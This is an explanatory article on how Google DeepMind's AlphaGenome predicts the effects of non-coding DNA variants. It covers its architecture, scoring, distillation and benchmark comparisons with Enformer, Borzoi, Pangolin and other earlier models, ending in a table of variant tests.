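# How AlphaGenome compares with earlier models at predicting the effects of DNA mutations

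## What the models predict, and which models came before

AlphaGenome is a deep learning model from Google DeepMind. It takes up to a million letters of human or mouse DNA and predicts what laboratory experiments would measure, such as how much RNA the liver makes from each gene. Researchers mainly use it to predict the effects of mutations, by running it on the DNA with and without the change and comparing the two outputs. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) report that it matched or beat the strongest competing model on 25 of 26 such tests. The significance of that result depends on how well the older models already performed and on the quality of the human data used to check the predictions.

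### How a variant outside the protein code can act

The human genome is about three billion letters long, and each letter is one of the four bases A, C, G and T. Geneticists measure its length in base pairs (bp), thousands of base pairs (kb) or millions of base pairs (Mb). A variant is any difference from a standard sequence called the reference genome, such as a single changed letter or a short insertion or deletion (an indel). The reference genome's version of a position is the reference allele, and the changed version is the alternative allele.

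Humans have around 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make up barely 2% of the genome, as the geneticist Lluís Montoliu points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026). More than 98% of observed human variation is in non-coding DNA, according to Avsec and colleagues. The genetic code directly shows how a variant in coding sequence changes the protein, but there is no equivalent code for non-coding variants. They act on the machinery that controls which genes a cell uses and what it does with their RNA.

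Cells wind their DNA around proteins called histones, and biologists call the combination chromatin. Where the chromatin is loosely packed, the DNA is accessible, and proteins called transcription factors can bind to it. Each transcription factor binds to its own short pattern of letters, called a motif, so changing a single letter can disrupt a motif or create one. Disrupting a motif can stop the protein from binding, which can cause the surrounding DNA to close up and reduce the gene's expression (the amount of RNA the cell copies from it). Motifs cluster in promoters, which are beside the point where copying starts, and in enhancers, which can be hundreds of thousands of letters away from the gene they control.

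One example is a variant in *NLRC5*, a gene involved in immunity to viruses. About 35 kb past the gene's start, most people have a C but some have a T, which is associated with lower *NLRC5* expression in blood. In *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) ran both alleles through Enformer, an earlier DeepMind model. Enformer predicted the lower expression, and the predicted effect depended on a motif for the transcription factor SP1.

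Cells also splice the RNA after copying it, cutting out stretches called introns and joining the remaining pieces, called exons. Each intron starts at a splice site called a donor and ends at one called an acceptor. A variant can weaken a splice site or make a new one, and the cell may then skip an exon or keep a piece of intron, which can wreck the protein even when the variant lies in non-coding DNA. Linder, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence as a unifying model*, show a milder case from the testis, where a one-letter variant weakens one possible acceptor and cells make more of a longer version of the exon.

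Finally, in a step called polyadenylation, the cell cuts the RNA at its far end (the 3′ end) and adds a tail made of the letter A. Many genes have several possible cutting sites. The site used affects the length of the untranslated stretch at the end of the RNA, and often how long the RNA survives. A variant can change how often each site is used by altering the motifs around it.

All of these effects depend on the tissue. A variant that breaks a motif should do little in a cell that lacks the transcription factor that binds that motif.

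### Genome tracks

Laboratories can measure each of these steps along the whole genome. The result is a genome track, which gives a value for every position, or every small bin of positions, from one type of experiment in one tissue or cell type. An RNA-seq track comes from sequencing fragments of a tissue's RNA and counting how many match each position. The counts are high over exons, low over introns and drop where the RNA ends, so one track reflects expression, splicing and polyadenylation. DNase-seq and ATAC-seq tracks show accessibility, which they measure using enzymes that cut DNA where it is open. ChIP-seq tracks show where a chosen transcription factor binds or where histones carry a particular chemical mark. CAGE counts the starting ends of RNA molecules. Each type of measurement is called a modality.

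A sequence-to-function model predicts genome tracks from DNA sequence. During training, the model receives stretches of the reference genome, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters until its predicted tracks resemble the measured ones. Researchers keep some regions of the genome out of training and test the model's predictions on them.

To score a variant, researchers run the model twice, once with each allele, and reduce the difference between the two sets of predicted tracks to a single number, the variant score. The variant need not have been found in a patient or recorded in a database. For example, if a motif coincides with open chromatin at thousands of places in the liver training data, the model should predict lower accessibility in liver for a sequence with a broken copy of that motif.

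Accuracy on tracks is weak evidence that a model can predict the effects of variants, so variants need their own tests. Training rewards a model for telling apart regions of the genome that differ in thousands of letters, while a variant test compares two sequences that differ in one. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023) point out in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* that two genes usually differ in their promoters, their enhancers and their surroundings on the chromosome, so a good correlation between predicted and measured expression across genes does not show which of these features produced it. A model could rank most genes correctly from their promoters alone and still miss the effect of every variant in an enhancer.

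### QTLs, fine-mapping and the GTEx data

Most of those tests rely on natural differences between people. A quantitative trait locus, or QTL, is a variant associated with higher or lower values of a measured quantity across many people. To find QTLs for expression (eQTLs), researchers take the same tissue from many people, measure the RNA from a gene in each sample and sequence each person's genome. For every variant near the gene, they then test whether expression differs between people with zero, one or two copies of the alternative allele. The slope of that relationship is the effect size, and its sign gives the direction. The same procedure yields sQTLs for splicing, paQTLs for polyadenylation, caQTLs (measured by ATAC-seq) and dsQTLs (measured by DNase-seq) for chromatin accessibility, and bQTLs for the binding of a protein.

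The largest source for the expression and splicing tests is the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx), which collects tissue from deceased donors. *The GTEx Consortium atlas of genetic regulatory effects across human tissues* (2020) analysed 15,201 RNA samples from 838 donors, covering 49 tissues and cell lines. It found at least one nearby eQTL for 23,268 genes, including almost 95% of the protein-coding genes it could detect, and a nearby sQTL for 14,424. About 85% of the donors were European American. The number of QTLs found in a tissue correlates strongly with the number of samples (0.95), so finding no QTL in a tissue with few samples is very weak evidence that none exists.

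The consortium also found that about 4.3 million variants were significantly associated with expression, or 43% of all variants with a frequency of at least 1%. Probably only a small fraction of these have any effect. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so neighbouring variants are often inherited together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. For example, two variants 500 letters apart might always occur together in a population. If one raises a gene's expression by a fifth and the other does nothing, both show exactly the same association, and adding more donors from that population won't reveal which one is responsible.

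Fine-mapping uses statistics to try to separate variants that are imperfectly linked. It draws on data from people who have one variant of a block without the others, and assigns each variant a posterior inclusion probability (PIP), the estimated probability that it is a cause of the association. In a block of three variants, probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 would nearly identify the cause, but 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 would leave it unclear. Researchers also report credible sets, which are groups of variants that together contain the cause with a stated probability. In GTEx, the typical 90% credible set held six variants according to one of the three methods the consortium tried, and only 9.3% of the eQTLs had a single variant with a probability above 0.8.

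Fine-mapping gave a clearer result for the gene *CBX8*, where it narrowed the credible set to three variants, one of which disrupts a motif for the transcription factor EGR1. The strength of the eQTL also varied across tissues with the amount of EGR1 present. This is decent evidence, obtained without editing cells, that the variant affects *CBX8* expression by disrupting EGR1 binding.

In *AlphaGenome*, the June 2025 preprint of the Nature paper, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues count a single-letter eQTL variant as causal if its estimated probability of being causal (PIP) is at least 0.9 and as non-causal if its PIP is below 0.01. They leave out everything in between. The Enformer team used practically the same cut-offs in 2021. These labels are good, but they are still estimates. Even with perfectly calibrated probabilities, about one in ten variants with a PIP of 0.9 would be a false positive.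 The selection also favours variants that are common enough, and have strong enough effects, to be detected in a few hundred donors. A model's score on such a test is therefore less informative about very rare variants, which are often the ones a doctor wants to know about.

Sequence models are appealing because linkage does not affect their predictions. The researcher can change one letter and leave its neighbours alone. Avsec and colleagues' goal for Enformer was to reproduce the results of an eQTL study without measuring hundreds of people.

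### Four ways to score a prediction

Models are tested on QTLs in three ways. In a causality task, the model distinguishes causal variants from matched controls. In a sign task, it predicts the direction of a variant's effect, and in a coefficient task, it predicts the effect's signed size. Four metrics cover nearly all of these tests.

For example, a causality test might contain 20 variants, of which 2 are causal. A model scores all 20 and ranks the causal ones first and fourth.

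The auROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen causal variant ranks above a randomly chosen control. Pairing each of the 2 causal variants with each of the 18 controls gives 36 pairs. The causal variant in first place ranks above all 18 controls and the one in fourth place ranks above 16, so the auROC is 34/36, or 0.94. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, because the causal variant is equally likely to rank above or below the control in each pair.

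The auPRC (area under the precision–recall curve) depends on how few non-causal variants rank near the top of the list. Going down the ranking, precision is the share of variants picked so far that are causal, and recall is the share of all causal variants found so far. If a list's two causal variants rank first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, and the usual calculation averages these to give 0.75. If one variant in ten is causal and the order is random, precision stays around 0.10 at every level of recall, so the auPRC in a reasonably large test is about 0.10. In general, a random ranking has an auPRC equal to the share of variants that are causal.

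This can make comparisons of auPRC between tests misleading. If the same model is tested with ten times as many controls of the same difficulty, 20 of the 180 controls outrank the second causal variant. The auROC is still 0.94, but the auPRC falls to 0.55 because the precision at the second causal variant is now 2/22. Avsec and colleagues had this problem with two sets of enhancer experiments, the first with about ten negatives for every positive and the second with about four. Guessing would score about 0.09 on the first set and 0.20 on the second, so an auPRC of 0.3 would be a much better result on the first.

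Coefficient tasks are scored by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Pearson's correlation measures how well the points fit a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. Suppose four variants have measured effects of −1, 0, 1 and 10, and a model predicts −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Spearman's correlation is 1 because the order is right, but Pearson's is 0.87 because the last prediction is too small relative to the others. Neither metric depends on the absolute scale of the predictions, so if the model had predicted 1.0 for the last variant, Pearson's correlation would also be 1, even though every non-zero prediction would be a tenth of the measured effect.

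### The models before AlphaGenome

By 2025, researchers studying a non-coding variant could choose from several good tools, each with a limitation. The table lists those most relevant to the comparisons with AlphaGenome. "Short" means roughly 10 kb or less.

| Model | DNA input | Output resolution | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpliceAI | Short | 1 bp | The probability that a position is a splice donor or acceptor |
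| Pangolin | Short | 1 bp | Splice sites and their usage, without separating donors from acceptors |
| DeltaSplice | Short | 1 bp | Splice sites and how often cells use them |
| AbSplice | Scores from other tools | One score per variant and tissue | Whether a rare variant causes abnormal splicing in a given tissue |
| ChromBPNet | Short | 1 bp | Chromatin accessibility, with a separate model for each cell type |
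| Enformer | 197 kb | 128 bp | Accessibility, protein binding, histone marks and CAGE |
| Borzoi | 524 kb | 32 bp | The same modalities as Enformer, plus RNA-seq |

The splicing models and ChromBPNet are specialized. They work well enough with a short input because much of what determines a splice site or an open stretch of chromatin lies close by. Linder and colleagues give 500 to 2,000 bp as the typical input length for models of accessibility and protein binding. AbSplice differs from the others because it is an ensemble. Researchers train it on labelled examples of abnormal splicing, and its inputs include other tools' predictions.

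Enformer and Borzoi belong to a line of generalist models. *Sequential regulatory activity prediction across chromosomes with convolutional neural networks* (Kelley and colleagues, 2018) describes an early one, Basenji, which was built to predict many kinds of track for many cell types at once. Basenji and its successor Basenji2 used convolutions, which combine each position with its near neighbours, so information has to pass through many layers to travel far. Basenji2 accepted 131 kb of DNA, but each prediction could use only 55 kb of it, according to *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang and colleagues, 2023).

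Enformer replaced most of the older models' components with attention, the operation behind large language models, which links every position directly to every other. It could use DNA up to about 100 kb on either side of a gene's start, compared with about 20 kb for the older models. Avsec and colleagues estimated that this raised the share of known enhancer–gene pairs within range from 47% to 84%. Enformer predicts 5,313 human tracks from one input.

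Borzoi kept the core of Enformer and added predictions of RNA-seq, which Enformer lacked. RNA-seq is hard to predict because the reads at the far end of a long gene may lie hundreds of kb from the promoter that controls how many there are. Calico, a Google sister company, therefore extended the model's input to 524 kb. The resulting model can predict effects on expression, splicing and polyadenylation. It also outperformed Enformer in Linder and colleagues' tests on GTEx eQTLs. The mean auROC for identifying causal variants rose from 0.747 to 0.794, and the Spearman correlation with measured effect sizes rose from 0.227 to 0.334, which is still far too low for Borzoi to replace an eQTL study.

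### Two trade-offs

Avsec and colleagues describe two trade-offs that limited models before AlphaGenome. One is between input length and resolution, mostly because of the computation required. Attention compares every position with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of positions. Enformer first condenses its 196,608 letters into 1,536 positions of 128 bp each, which makes about 2.4 million comparisons. At single-letter resolution, the same stretch would need about 39 billion, more than 16,000 times as many. The Enformer team judged that infeasible on 2021 hardware. Borzoi also runs its attention at 128 bp, then uses extra layers to produce output in 32 bp bins.

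Coarse bins can hide fine detail. If a variant moves a splice site by five letters, it may ruin the protein but hardly change the average RNA coverage in a 32-bp bin. A 128-bp bin can also hide a transcription factor's footprint on the DNA. Specialist models avoid this by working letter by letter on a short input, but that input leaves out any enhancer that lies further away.

A model may also make little use of a long input. Karollus and colleagues masked the outer parts of Enformer's input step by step and measured how accurately it predicted gene expression. Wider windows consistently improved accuracy, but most of the 196 kb made very little difference. The length column in the table is therefore an upper limit on how much sequence a model can take into account, and Enformer, at least, used much less than its limit.

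The other trade-off is between breadth and specialisation. A generalist covers many modalities in one run but can be less accurate than a dedicated tool at that tool's own task. By the time of Borzoi, this penalty had become rather small. Pangolin beat Borzoi by only about 0.01 in auPRC at telling causal sQTLs from matched controls. Borzoi did better than APARENT2, a specialist in polyadenylation, on paQTLs, although the gap narrowed once Linder and colleagues gave APARENT2 extra information about how often cells use each cutting site. Close to the cutting sites, averaging the rankings of Borzoi and two specialists worked better than using any one of them alone, which suggests that each captured information that the others did not. Borzoi's clearest weakness was that it had not learned to predict how splicing differs from one tissue to another.

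Specialist models have a more practical drawback that single-modality benchmarks cannot show. Someone who finds an unfamiliar non-coding variant in a patient usually does not know which step it disturbs. In 2025 that person might have run Pangolin for splicing, ChromBPNet for accessibility (if a version existed for the right cell type) and Borzoi for expression, then had to weigh three scores on different scales. Even for splicing, the predictions were incomplete, because SpliceAI and Pangolin score individual splice sites but do not predict splice junctions, meaning which donor the cell will join to which acceptor. No model in the table both took hundreds of kb of DNA as input and made predictions at single-letter resolution.

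## How AlphaGenome turns a mutation into a score

Avsec and colleagues illustrate AlphaGenome's scoring with rs9610445, a variant on chromosome 22 where the reference allele is A and the alternative is C. In GTEx, people with the C have lower expression of a nearby gene, *APOL4*, in the sigmoid colon, and fine-mapping gives the variant a probability of about 0.9 of causing this difference.

### From letters to tracks

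The input is 1,048,576 letters long (2 to the power of 20), with the variant in the middle and about 524,000 letters on either side. Google DeepMind's sample code, published with the model, runs this example on the stretch of chromosome 22 from position 35,677,410 to 36,725,986. The model runs on two copies of this stretch, identical except that one has an A at the centre and the other has a C.

Each copy passes through an encoder, a transformer and a decoder, which Avsec and colleagues describe in the preprint. The encoder shortens the sequence. Its first convolution combines the letters in a 15-letter window, and later ones span five positions. The encoder halves the length seven times, each time keeping the larger of every two neighbouring values, until 8,192 positions remain, each representing 128 bp. The number of values describing each position grows from 768 to 1,536, which leaves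 more room to record what those 128 letters contained. Each position also reflects the 513 letters on either side of it, so a one-letter change can affect only about nine of the 8,192 positions at this stage.

The transformer, a stack of nine attention blocks, spreads that difference further. Each position uses information from every other, so a changed enhancer can affect the prediction at a promoter hundreds of kb away. The 8,192 positions require about 67 million pairwise comparisons, 28 times as many as in Enformer. The model also keeps a grid of 512 by 512 cells, each describing the relationship between two blocks of 2,048 bp. It uses this grid in the attention step and to predict contact maps, which show how often two parts of a folded chromosome touch.

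The decoder doubles the number of positions seven times, until there is again one per DNA letter. This alone would blur the result, because the 128-bp positions keep little record of exactly where each feature was. So at every stage the decoder adds back the encoder's intermediate values at the same resolution, a design taken from U-Net, an image-processing network. These values preserve local detail without passing through the transformer, which supplies the long-range information.

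AlphaGenome largely escapes the trade-off between input length and resolution by running attention at 128 bp, as Enformer and Borzoi do, and then restoring single-letter (1 bp) resolution. Doing this over a full megabase takes a lot of computation in training, so the team split each input into eight pieces of 131 kb and gave each piece to a different processor. The processors exchange information where attention requires it.

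The complete model has about 450 million parameters. For nearly all tracks, the last step is a simple weighted sum of the values at each position, with different weights for each track. The 5,930 human tracks fall into 11 output types:

| Output type | What it measures | Human tracks | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq | Amount of RNA at each position | 667 | 1 bp |
| CAGE | Starting ends of RNA | 546 | 1 bp |
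| PRO-cap | Starting ends of newly made RNA | 12 | 1 bp |
| DNase-seq | Accessibility | 305 | 1 bp |
| ATAC-seq | Accessibility | 167 | 1 bp |
| Splice sites | Donors and acceptors on each strand | 4 | 1 bp |
| Splice site usage | How often cells use each site | 734 | 1 bp |
| Splice junctions | Which donor joins which acceptor | 734 | 1 bp |
| Transcription factor ChIP-seq | Protein binding | 1,617 | 128 bp |
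| Histone ChIP-seq | Chemical marks on histones | 1,116 | 128 bp |
| Contact maps | Contacts between parts of a chromosome | 28 | 2,048 bp |

AlphaGenome also predicts 1,128 mouse tracks. Tracks for protein binding and histone marks make up nearly half of the human total, and their resolution is no finer than Enformer's.

### The window score and the exon score

The single-letter tracks alone contain about 2.5 billion predicted values for each allele, and most of them hardly differ between the A and the C. A scorer takes the part of each track relevant to a given question and reduces it to one number. Avsec and colleagues recommend 19 scorers, which they chose by testing alternatives on a set of development variants.

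For accessibility and protein binding, the scorer adds up the predicted signal in a window of 501 bp centred on the variant and compares the two alleles:

window score = log₂(alternative sum + 1) − log₂(reference sum + 1)

If the sum falls from 399 to 199, the score is log₂(200) − log₂(400), or −1. A score of −1 therefore means the signal roughly halved, and +1 means it roughly doubled. The 1 added to each sum matters only when the signal is weak. A fall from 0.2 to 0.1, also a halving, scores only −0.13, which keeps trivial changes in closed chromatin from getting large scores. AlphaGenome uses the same formula for CAGE and PRO-cap. For histone marks, the window is 2,001 bp because some marks spread over a wider area.

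A window around the variant would be useless for the expression of a gene 100 kb away. The expression scorer therefore averages the predicted RNA-seq signal over the exons of one gene, wherever the variant lies:

expression score = log(alternative mean + 0.001) − log(reference mean + 0.001)

The constants in both formulas come from Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*, which documents AlphaGenome 2 but describes the same two calculations as the preprint. The 0.001 does much less than the 1 to prevent tiny signals from producing large scores. If a gene's predicted mean falls from 0.001 to zero, the score is the same as for a real halving in a highly expressed gene. Some of the 19 scorers help to catch such cases because they report the higher of the two alleles' signals instead of the difference, which shows whether the gene or regulatory element is active in that tissue.

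The scorer calculates an expression score in every RNA-seq track for every gene that fits completely inside the input, so one variant can have thousands of expression scores. Someone who wants a single number has to pick a gene and a tissue, or take the largest score. The sample output in Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring* has 121,956 rows.

Both formulas lose information. If a variant moves accessibility from one side of the window to the other, the sum doesn't change and the score is zero. Likewise, a slightly shifted splice site barely affects the average over a gene's exons, which is one reason AlphaGenome has separate scorers for splicing.

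After an insertion or deletion, the two copies no longer line up, so the scorer maps the alternative version back onto the reference positions. It represents inserted letters by the highest value among them and gives deleted letters a value of zero.

### The result for *APOL4*

For *APOL4* in the sigmoid colon, the expression score is −1.52. If the logarithm is natural, as Google DeepMind's notation suggests, the predicted expression with the C is about 22% of that with the A. (With base 2 it would be 35%.)

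The measured effect in GTEx is −0.709. This figure is a slope per copy of the C, while AlphaGenome's score is a log ratio between two sequences. Because the scales differ, the twofold difference between the numbers doesn't mean that AlphaGenome overestimated the effect. For a single variant, only the sign of the predicted effect can be checked directly, and here it is right. To test the sizes, Avsec and colleagues use Spearman's correlation across many variants.

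They also used in silico mutagenesis to look for the reason behind the prediction. They changed each letter in a 20-letter window around the variant to each of its three alternatives and scored every change, first with the A in place and then with the C. With the A, the letters where any substitution changes the score a lot form what looks like a splice donor, and the C disrupts it. The likely explanation is that cells with the C splice the RNA wrongly and end up with less of it. In GTEx, the same variant is also linked to differences in splicing, which offers some independent support.

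This example shows how several outputs can help explain one variant. An expression score flagged the change, and the sequence around it pointed to splicing. But the example is weak evidence of accuracy, because the team chose it and used chromosome 22, among others, to develop the scoring methods. The splicing explanation also comes mostly from the model, so confirming it would take an experiment, such as editing the letter in cells and sequencing their RNA.

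### Quantile scores

A raw score of −0.3 might be extreme for one track and ordinary for another. To put all tracks on the same scale, the team ran the scorers on 348,126 common single-letter variants from chromosome 22. Each has a frequency above 1% in at least one ancestry group of gnomAD, a large database of human variation. The resulting scores form a background distribution for each combination of scorer and track, which is used to rank new variants.

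For scores with a direction, the quantile score is twice the rank minus one, where the rank is the fraction of common variants with a lower score. A variant in the middle gets 0, and one that scores lower than 99% of common variants has a rank of 0.01 and gets −0.98. The *APOL4* variant has a quantile score of −1.00 after rounding, so at most about one common variant in 400 has a score that low on that track.

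Common variants are a sensible background because natural selection tends to remove variants with large harmful effects before they can spread. A quantile score does not measure the probability that a variant is harmful. The *APOL4* variant scores at the very bottom of the scale, yet many people carry it. The quantile score also saturates. Once a variant is more extreme than practically the whole background, a score of −1.00 cannot show whether expression falls by half or almost to nothing. And since most common variants presumably have little predicted effect, even a small raw change can rank high on some tracks. It is therefore best to read the raw and quantile scores together.

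According to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*, AlphaGenome 2 reports only raw scores, while the original model still provides calibrated quantile scores as well.

### Training on two genomes

AlphaGenome's training data pairs the human and mouse reference genomes with measured tracks from public projects, including GTEx and ENCODE, a large catalogue of regulatory DNA. It contains no list of variants and their effects. Adam Kosiorek, who developed the model with Avsec and colleagues, pointed out in a 2026 conference talk that the training data statistically amounts to two independent examples.

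In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the measured tracks from 1 Mb windows of DNA. Training mainly reduces two errors, one in the total signal predicted for each eighth of the window and the other in how the signal is distributed within that eighth. For RNA-seq, it also reduces a smaller error term for how each gene's expression is divided among tissues. To get more training examples from the same two genomes, the team randomly shifted each window by up to 1,024 letters and gave the model the opposite DNA strand half the time.

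A run covers 960,000 windows and takes about four hours on 512 processor cores. The two genomes together would fill fewer than 6,000 non-overlapping windows, so a run covers each stretch of DNA well over a hundred times on average.

The team pretrained two sets of models. One set was for the track tests, which need DNA that the models didn't see in training. For this set, the team divided the genome into eight sections and trained models on four different splits, or folds, each with six sections for training, one for validation and one for testing. They also discarded any test window that overlapped a training window. These fold models beat the best outside model on 22 of 24 track tests.

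To predict the effects of variants, the team trained another 64 models on the whole genome, each from a different random starting point. The training data therefore included the reference sequence around every test variant, but not the variants' measured effects. Whether this overlap biases the tests depends on how the team built them. The team uses these 64 models, the teachers, only to train one final model, the student, in a second stage called distillation.

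### Why the student trains on mutated DNA

The student has the same architecture as its teachers but is trained on their predictions instead of laboratory measurements, so the team can use DNA that no laboratory has measured. They replace 4% of the letters in each window at random, about 42,000 letters in a full megabase, and add on average one insertion, deletion or inversion of up to 20 letters. A teacher predicts the tracks for the altered sequence, and the student learns to match them.

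The same method would not work in pretraining. If the team mutated the input but kept the measured tracks as targets, the model would learn that mutations have no effect.

Avsec and colleagues report that distillation makes the student more robust and more accurate on variants. One plausible reason is that the mutated windows directly train the model's response to sequence changes. Suppose a stretch of liver DNA is open because of one motif. A student trained only on the reference sequence could predict the open chromatin from other nearby features without using the motif. But when 4% of letters are replaced, about a third of ten-letter motifs contain at least one replaced letter. If the damage lowers the teacher's prediction, a student that still predicts open chromatin has a large error, which training corrects.

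The other reason is that averaging reduces noise, which matters more when predicting variant effects than when predicting tracks. For example, four teachers might predict signals of 100, 104, 97 and 101 for the reference allele and 98, 105, 94 and 99 for the alternative. The predicted levels agree to within a few per cent, but the predicted effects are −2, +1, −3 and −2, so one teacher has even the direction wrong. The average effect, −1.5, is more reliable than any single teacher's.

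Running all 64 teachers on every window would be very slow, so the team put a different teacher on each of 64 graphics processors. Each window got its targets from only one teacher, and the team averaged the resulting updates to the student. Distillation took about three days and covered 16 million windows. The finished student takes less than a second per variant on one graphics processor.

Distillation cannot teach the student model about effects that all 64 teacher models miss. For example, if mutations in a distant enhancer don't change any teacher's predictions, they won't change the student's predictions either.

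To measure what each part of the design contributes, Avsec and colleagues ran ablations, in which they retrained models with one feature changed or removed. Leaving out the mutations reduced performance on all four of the variant tests for which they give numbers:

| Variant test | Change without mutated inputs |
|---|---|
| Direction of eQTL effects | −0.06 |
| Causal eQTLs | −0.01 |
| Causal sQTLs | −0.01 |
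| Rare variants behind abnormal splicing | −0.015 |

The top two figures are changes in auROC and the other two are changes in auPRC, so figures can be compared only within each pair. Without the mutations, the loss on eQTL direction is about as large as AlphaGenome's entire lead over Borzoi on that test, where their auROCs are 0.80 and 0.75. This comparison is rough because the distillation ablations used teachers trained on only part of the genome.

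The number of teachers also matters, though perhaps less than you might expect. The team compared students of 1, 4 and 64 teachers with ordinary ensembles, in which a user runs several pretrained models and averages their predictions. A student of 64 teachers performed about as well as an ensemble of four models, and sometimes better, while using a quarter of the computation per variant.

Even a student with a single teacher did better than a pretrained model on eQTL direction, caQTLs and abnormal splicing. With one teacher there is nothing to average, so the improvement must come from the rest of the procedure. The ablation above suggests that the mutated inputs account for a large part of it. Longer training may also help, since the student trains for 250,000 steps and each teacher for only 15,000.

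### Input length and the mix of data

The team chose a 1-Mb input to cover most of the enhancers that might control a gene. In 465 of 471 experimentally confirmed enhancer–gene pairs, the enhancer lies within 1 Mb of the gene. But with the variant in the middle, the input covers only about 0.5 Mb on either side of it.

To test whether longer inputs help, the team trained models on 8 kb, 32 kb, 131 kb, 512 kb and 1 Mb of DNA. Training and running the model on the full 1 Mb gave the best results overall. Models trained on 32 kb or less did worse even when given a full megabase at test time, so they had not learned to use the extra sequence. The 1-Mb model's accuracy fell steadily as the team shortened its input, but it often did about as well as a model trained specifically for the shorter length. Users who need faster results can therefore run the same model on less DNA and lose some accuracy.

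These results show that distance adds something on average, but not that the model handles distant enhancers well. Avsec and colleagues list elements more than 100 kb away among its remaining weaknesses.

Similar experiments tested whether learning many modalities together helps. The team trained the main body of the model on only one group of tracks, such as accessibility or splicing. They still trained the final layer for every other track, to measure how useful the resulting features were for tasks outside the group. The full model was generally better than these restricted versions, but the size of the benefit depended on the task. Accessibility data alone was enough to predict variant effects on accessibility, while eQTL prediction benefited from training on all the groups.

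Removing one group of output types and keeping the rest usually did little damage, which suggests that the groups overlap a good deal. When the team added groups one at a time, most of the improvement in variant prediction came from expression and accessibility, and later additions helped less. The model could probably do without some of its 11 output types when scoring variants, but keeping them helps users work out what a variant does.

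### How much single-letter resolution helps

AlphaGenome differs most clearly from Borzoi in predicting a value for each DNA letter, which improves the predicted tracks. In the results that Google DeepMind published with the model, the correlation between predicted and measured RNA-seq coverage at single-letter resolution is 0.59, which is 28% higher than Borzoi's. Borzoi predicts one value per 32 bp, so the team repeated each value 32 times to make this comparison. At Borzoi's own resolution, AlphaGenome's correlation is 0.78, which is 4.6% higher than Borzoi's. Most of the 28% gap probably comes from the edges of exons, where coverage changes abruptly and a 32-bp bin blurs the change.

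In ablations, the team trained models on targets at 1, 2, 8, 32 and 128 bp. The 1 bp targets gave the best predictions of ATAC-seq tracks and of how often each splice donor joins each acceptor, and accuracy generally fell as the targets became coarser. Target resolution hardly affected predictions of histone marks and contact maps, or performance on most of the variant tests.

Models trained on coarser targets can still score single-letter changes because they all read every letter of the input. A broken motif can lower the prediction for a 128-bp bin just as it lowers the prediction for one position. The scorers also discard most of the fine detail when they add up the signal over 501 bp or average it over a gene's exons. The team changed the targets but left most of the architecture alone, including the decoder. The experiment therefore shows that variant scoring hardly depends on single-letter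 targets, but it doesn't show whether a simpler model built for 32-bp output would do as well.

AlphaGenome's resolution is probably not the main reason for its gains on variants. Distillation on mutated DNA is the strongest candidate for the gains on eQTL direction, because performance drops substantially without the mutations. Ensembling alone is a less likely explanation, because Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome with an ensemble of Borzoi models on the eQTL tests. The gains on splicing may have a different cause, since AlphaGenome has three output types for splicing and Borzoi has none. Distilling Borzoi on mutated DNA in the same way would test the distillation explanation more directly, by showing how much of the gap remains.

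## How the 26 comparisons were chosen and counted

Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome with outside models in two sets of tests, one for tracks and one for variants. AlphaGenome did better than the outside model in 22 of the 24 track tests and at least as well in 25 of the 26 variant tests. The researchers used the fold models for the track tests and the distilled student for the variant tests.

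Each test compares AlphaGenome with the strongest outside model available for that task, usually Pangolin for splicing and Borzoi for expression. This is harder than beating any one of those models on every test, because AlphaGenome has to match several specialized models.

### The variant tests

The table lists the variant tests that the paper describes individually. A dash means the text gives a ranking but no score. In zero-shot tests, the team used each model's variant scores directly. In supervised tests, they trained a small extra model on labelled examples, with the variant scores as its inputs.

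This section introduces three data sources. ClinVar is a public archive of variants that laboratories and clinics have classed as harmful or harmless. MFASS is an experiment that measured how thousands of variants affect splicing in artificial genes. The CAGI5 challenge, a prediction contest, used massively parallel reporter assays (MPRAs), which measure how strongly short pieces of DNA drive a gene's activity when they are outside their natural place in the genome.

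| Modality | Task | Metric | Strongest outside model | Its score | AlphaGenome | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | Causal sQTLs | auPRC | Pangolin | – | – | Zero-shot |
| Splicing | Rare variants behind abnormal splicing | auPRC | Pangolin | – | – | Zero-shot |
| Splicing | Rare variants behind abnormal splicing | auPRC | AbSplice | – | – | Supervised |
| Splicing | ClinVar, deep intronic and synonymous | auPRC | Pangolin | 0.64 | 0.66 | Zero-shot |
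| Splicing | ClinVar, near splice sites | auPRC | Pangolin | 0.55 | 0.57 | Zero-shot |
| Splicing | ClinVar, missense | auPRC | DeltaSplice, Pangolin | 0.16 | 0.18 | Zero-shot |
| Splicing | MFASS | auPRC | Pangolin | 0.54 | 0.51 | Zero-shot |
| Polyadenylation | Causal paQTLs | auPRC | Borzoi | 0.621 | 0.629 | Zero-shot |
| Expression | Size of eQTL effects | Spearman | Borzoi | 0.39 | 0.49 | Zero-shot |
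| Expression | Sign of eQTL effects | auROC | Borzoi | 0.75 | 0.80 | Zero-shot |
| Expression | Causal eQTLs | auROC | Borzoi | – | 0.68 | Zero-shot |
| Expression | Causal eQTLs | auROC | Borzoi | 0.71 | 0.75 | Supervised |
| Expression | Enhancer–gene links | auPRC | Borzoi | – | – | Zero-shot |
| Accessibility | Size of caQTL and dsQTL effects (five datasets) | Pearson | ChromBPNet | – | – | Zero-shot |
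| Accessibility | Causal caQTLs and dsQTLs (three datasets) | auPRC | Borzoi | – | – | Zero-shot |
| Accessibility | CAGI5 reporter assays | Pearson | Borzoi | – | 0.57 zero-shot, 0.65 supervised | Both |
| Protein binding | Size of bQTL effects | Pearson | Borzoi | – | 0.55 | Zero-shot |
| Protein binding | Causal bQTLs | auPRC | Borzoi | – | – | Zero-shot |

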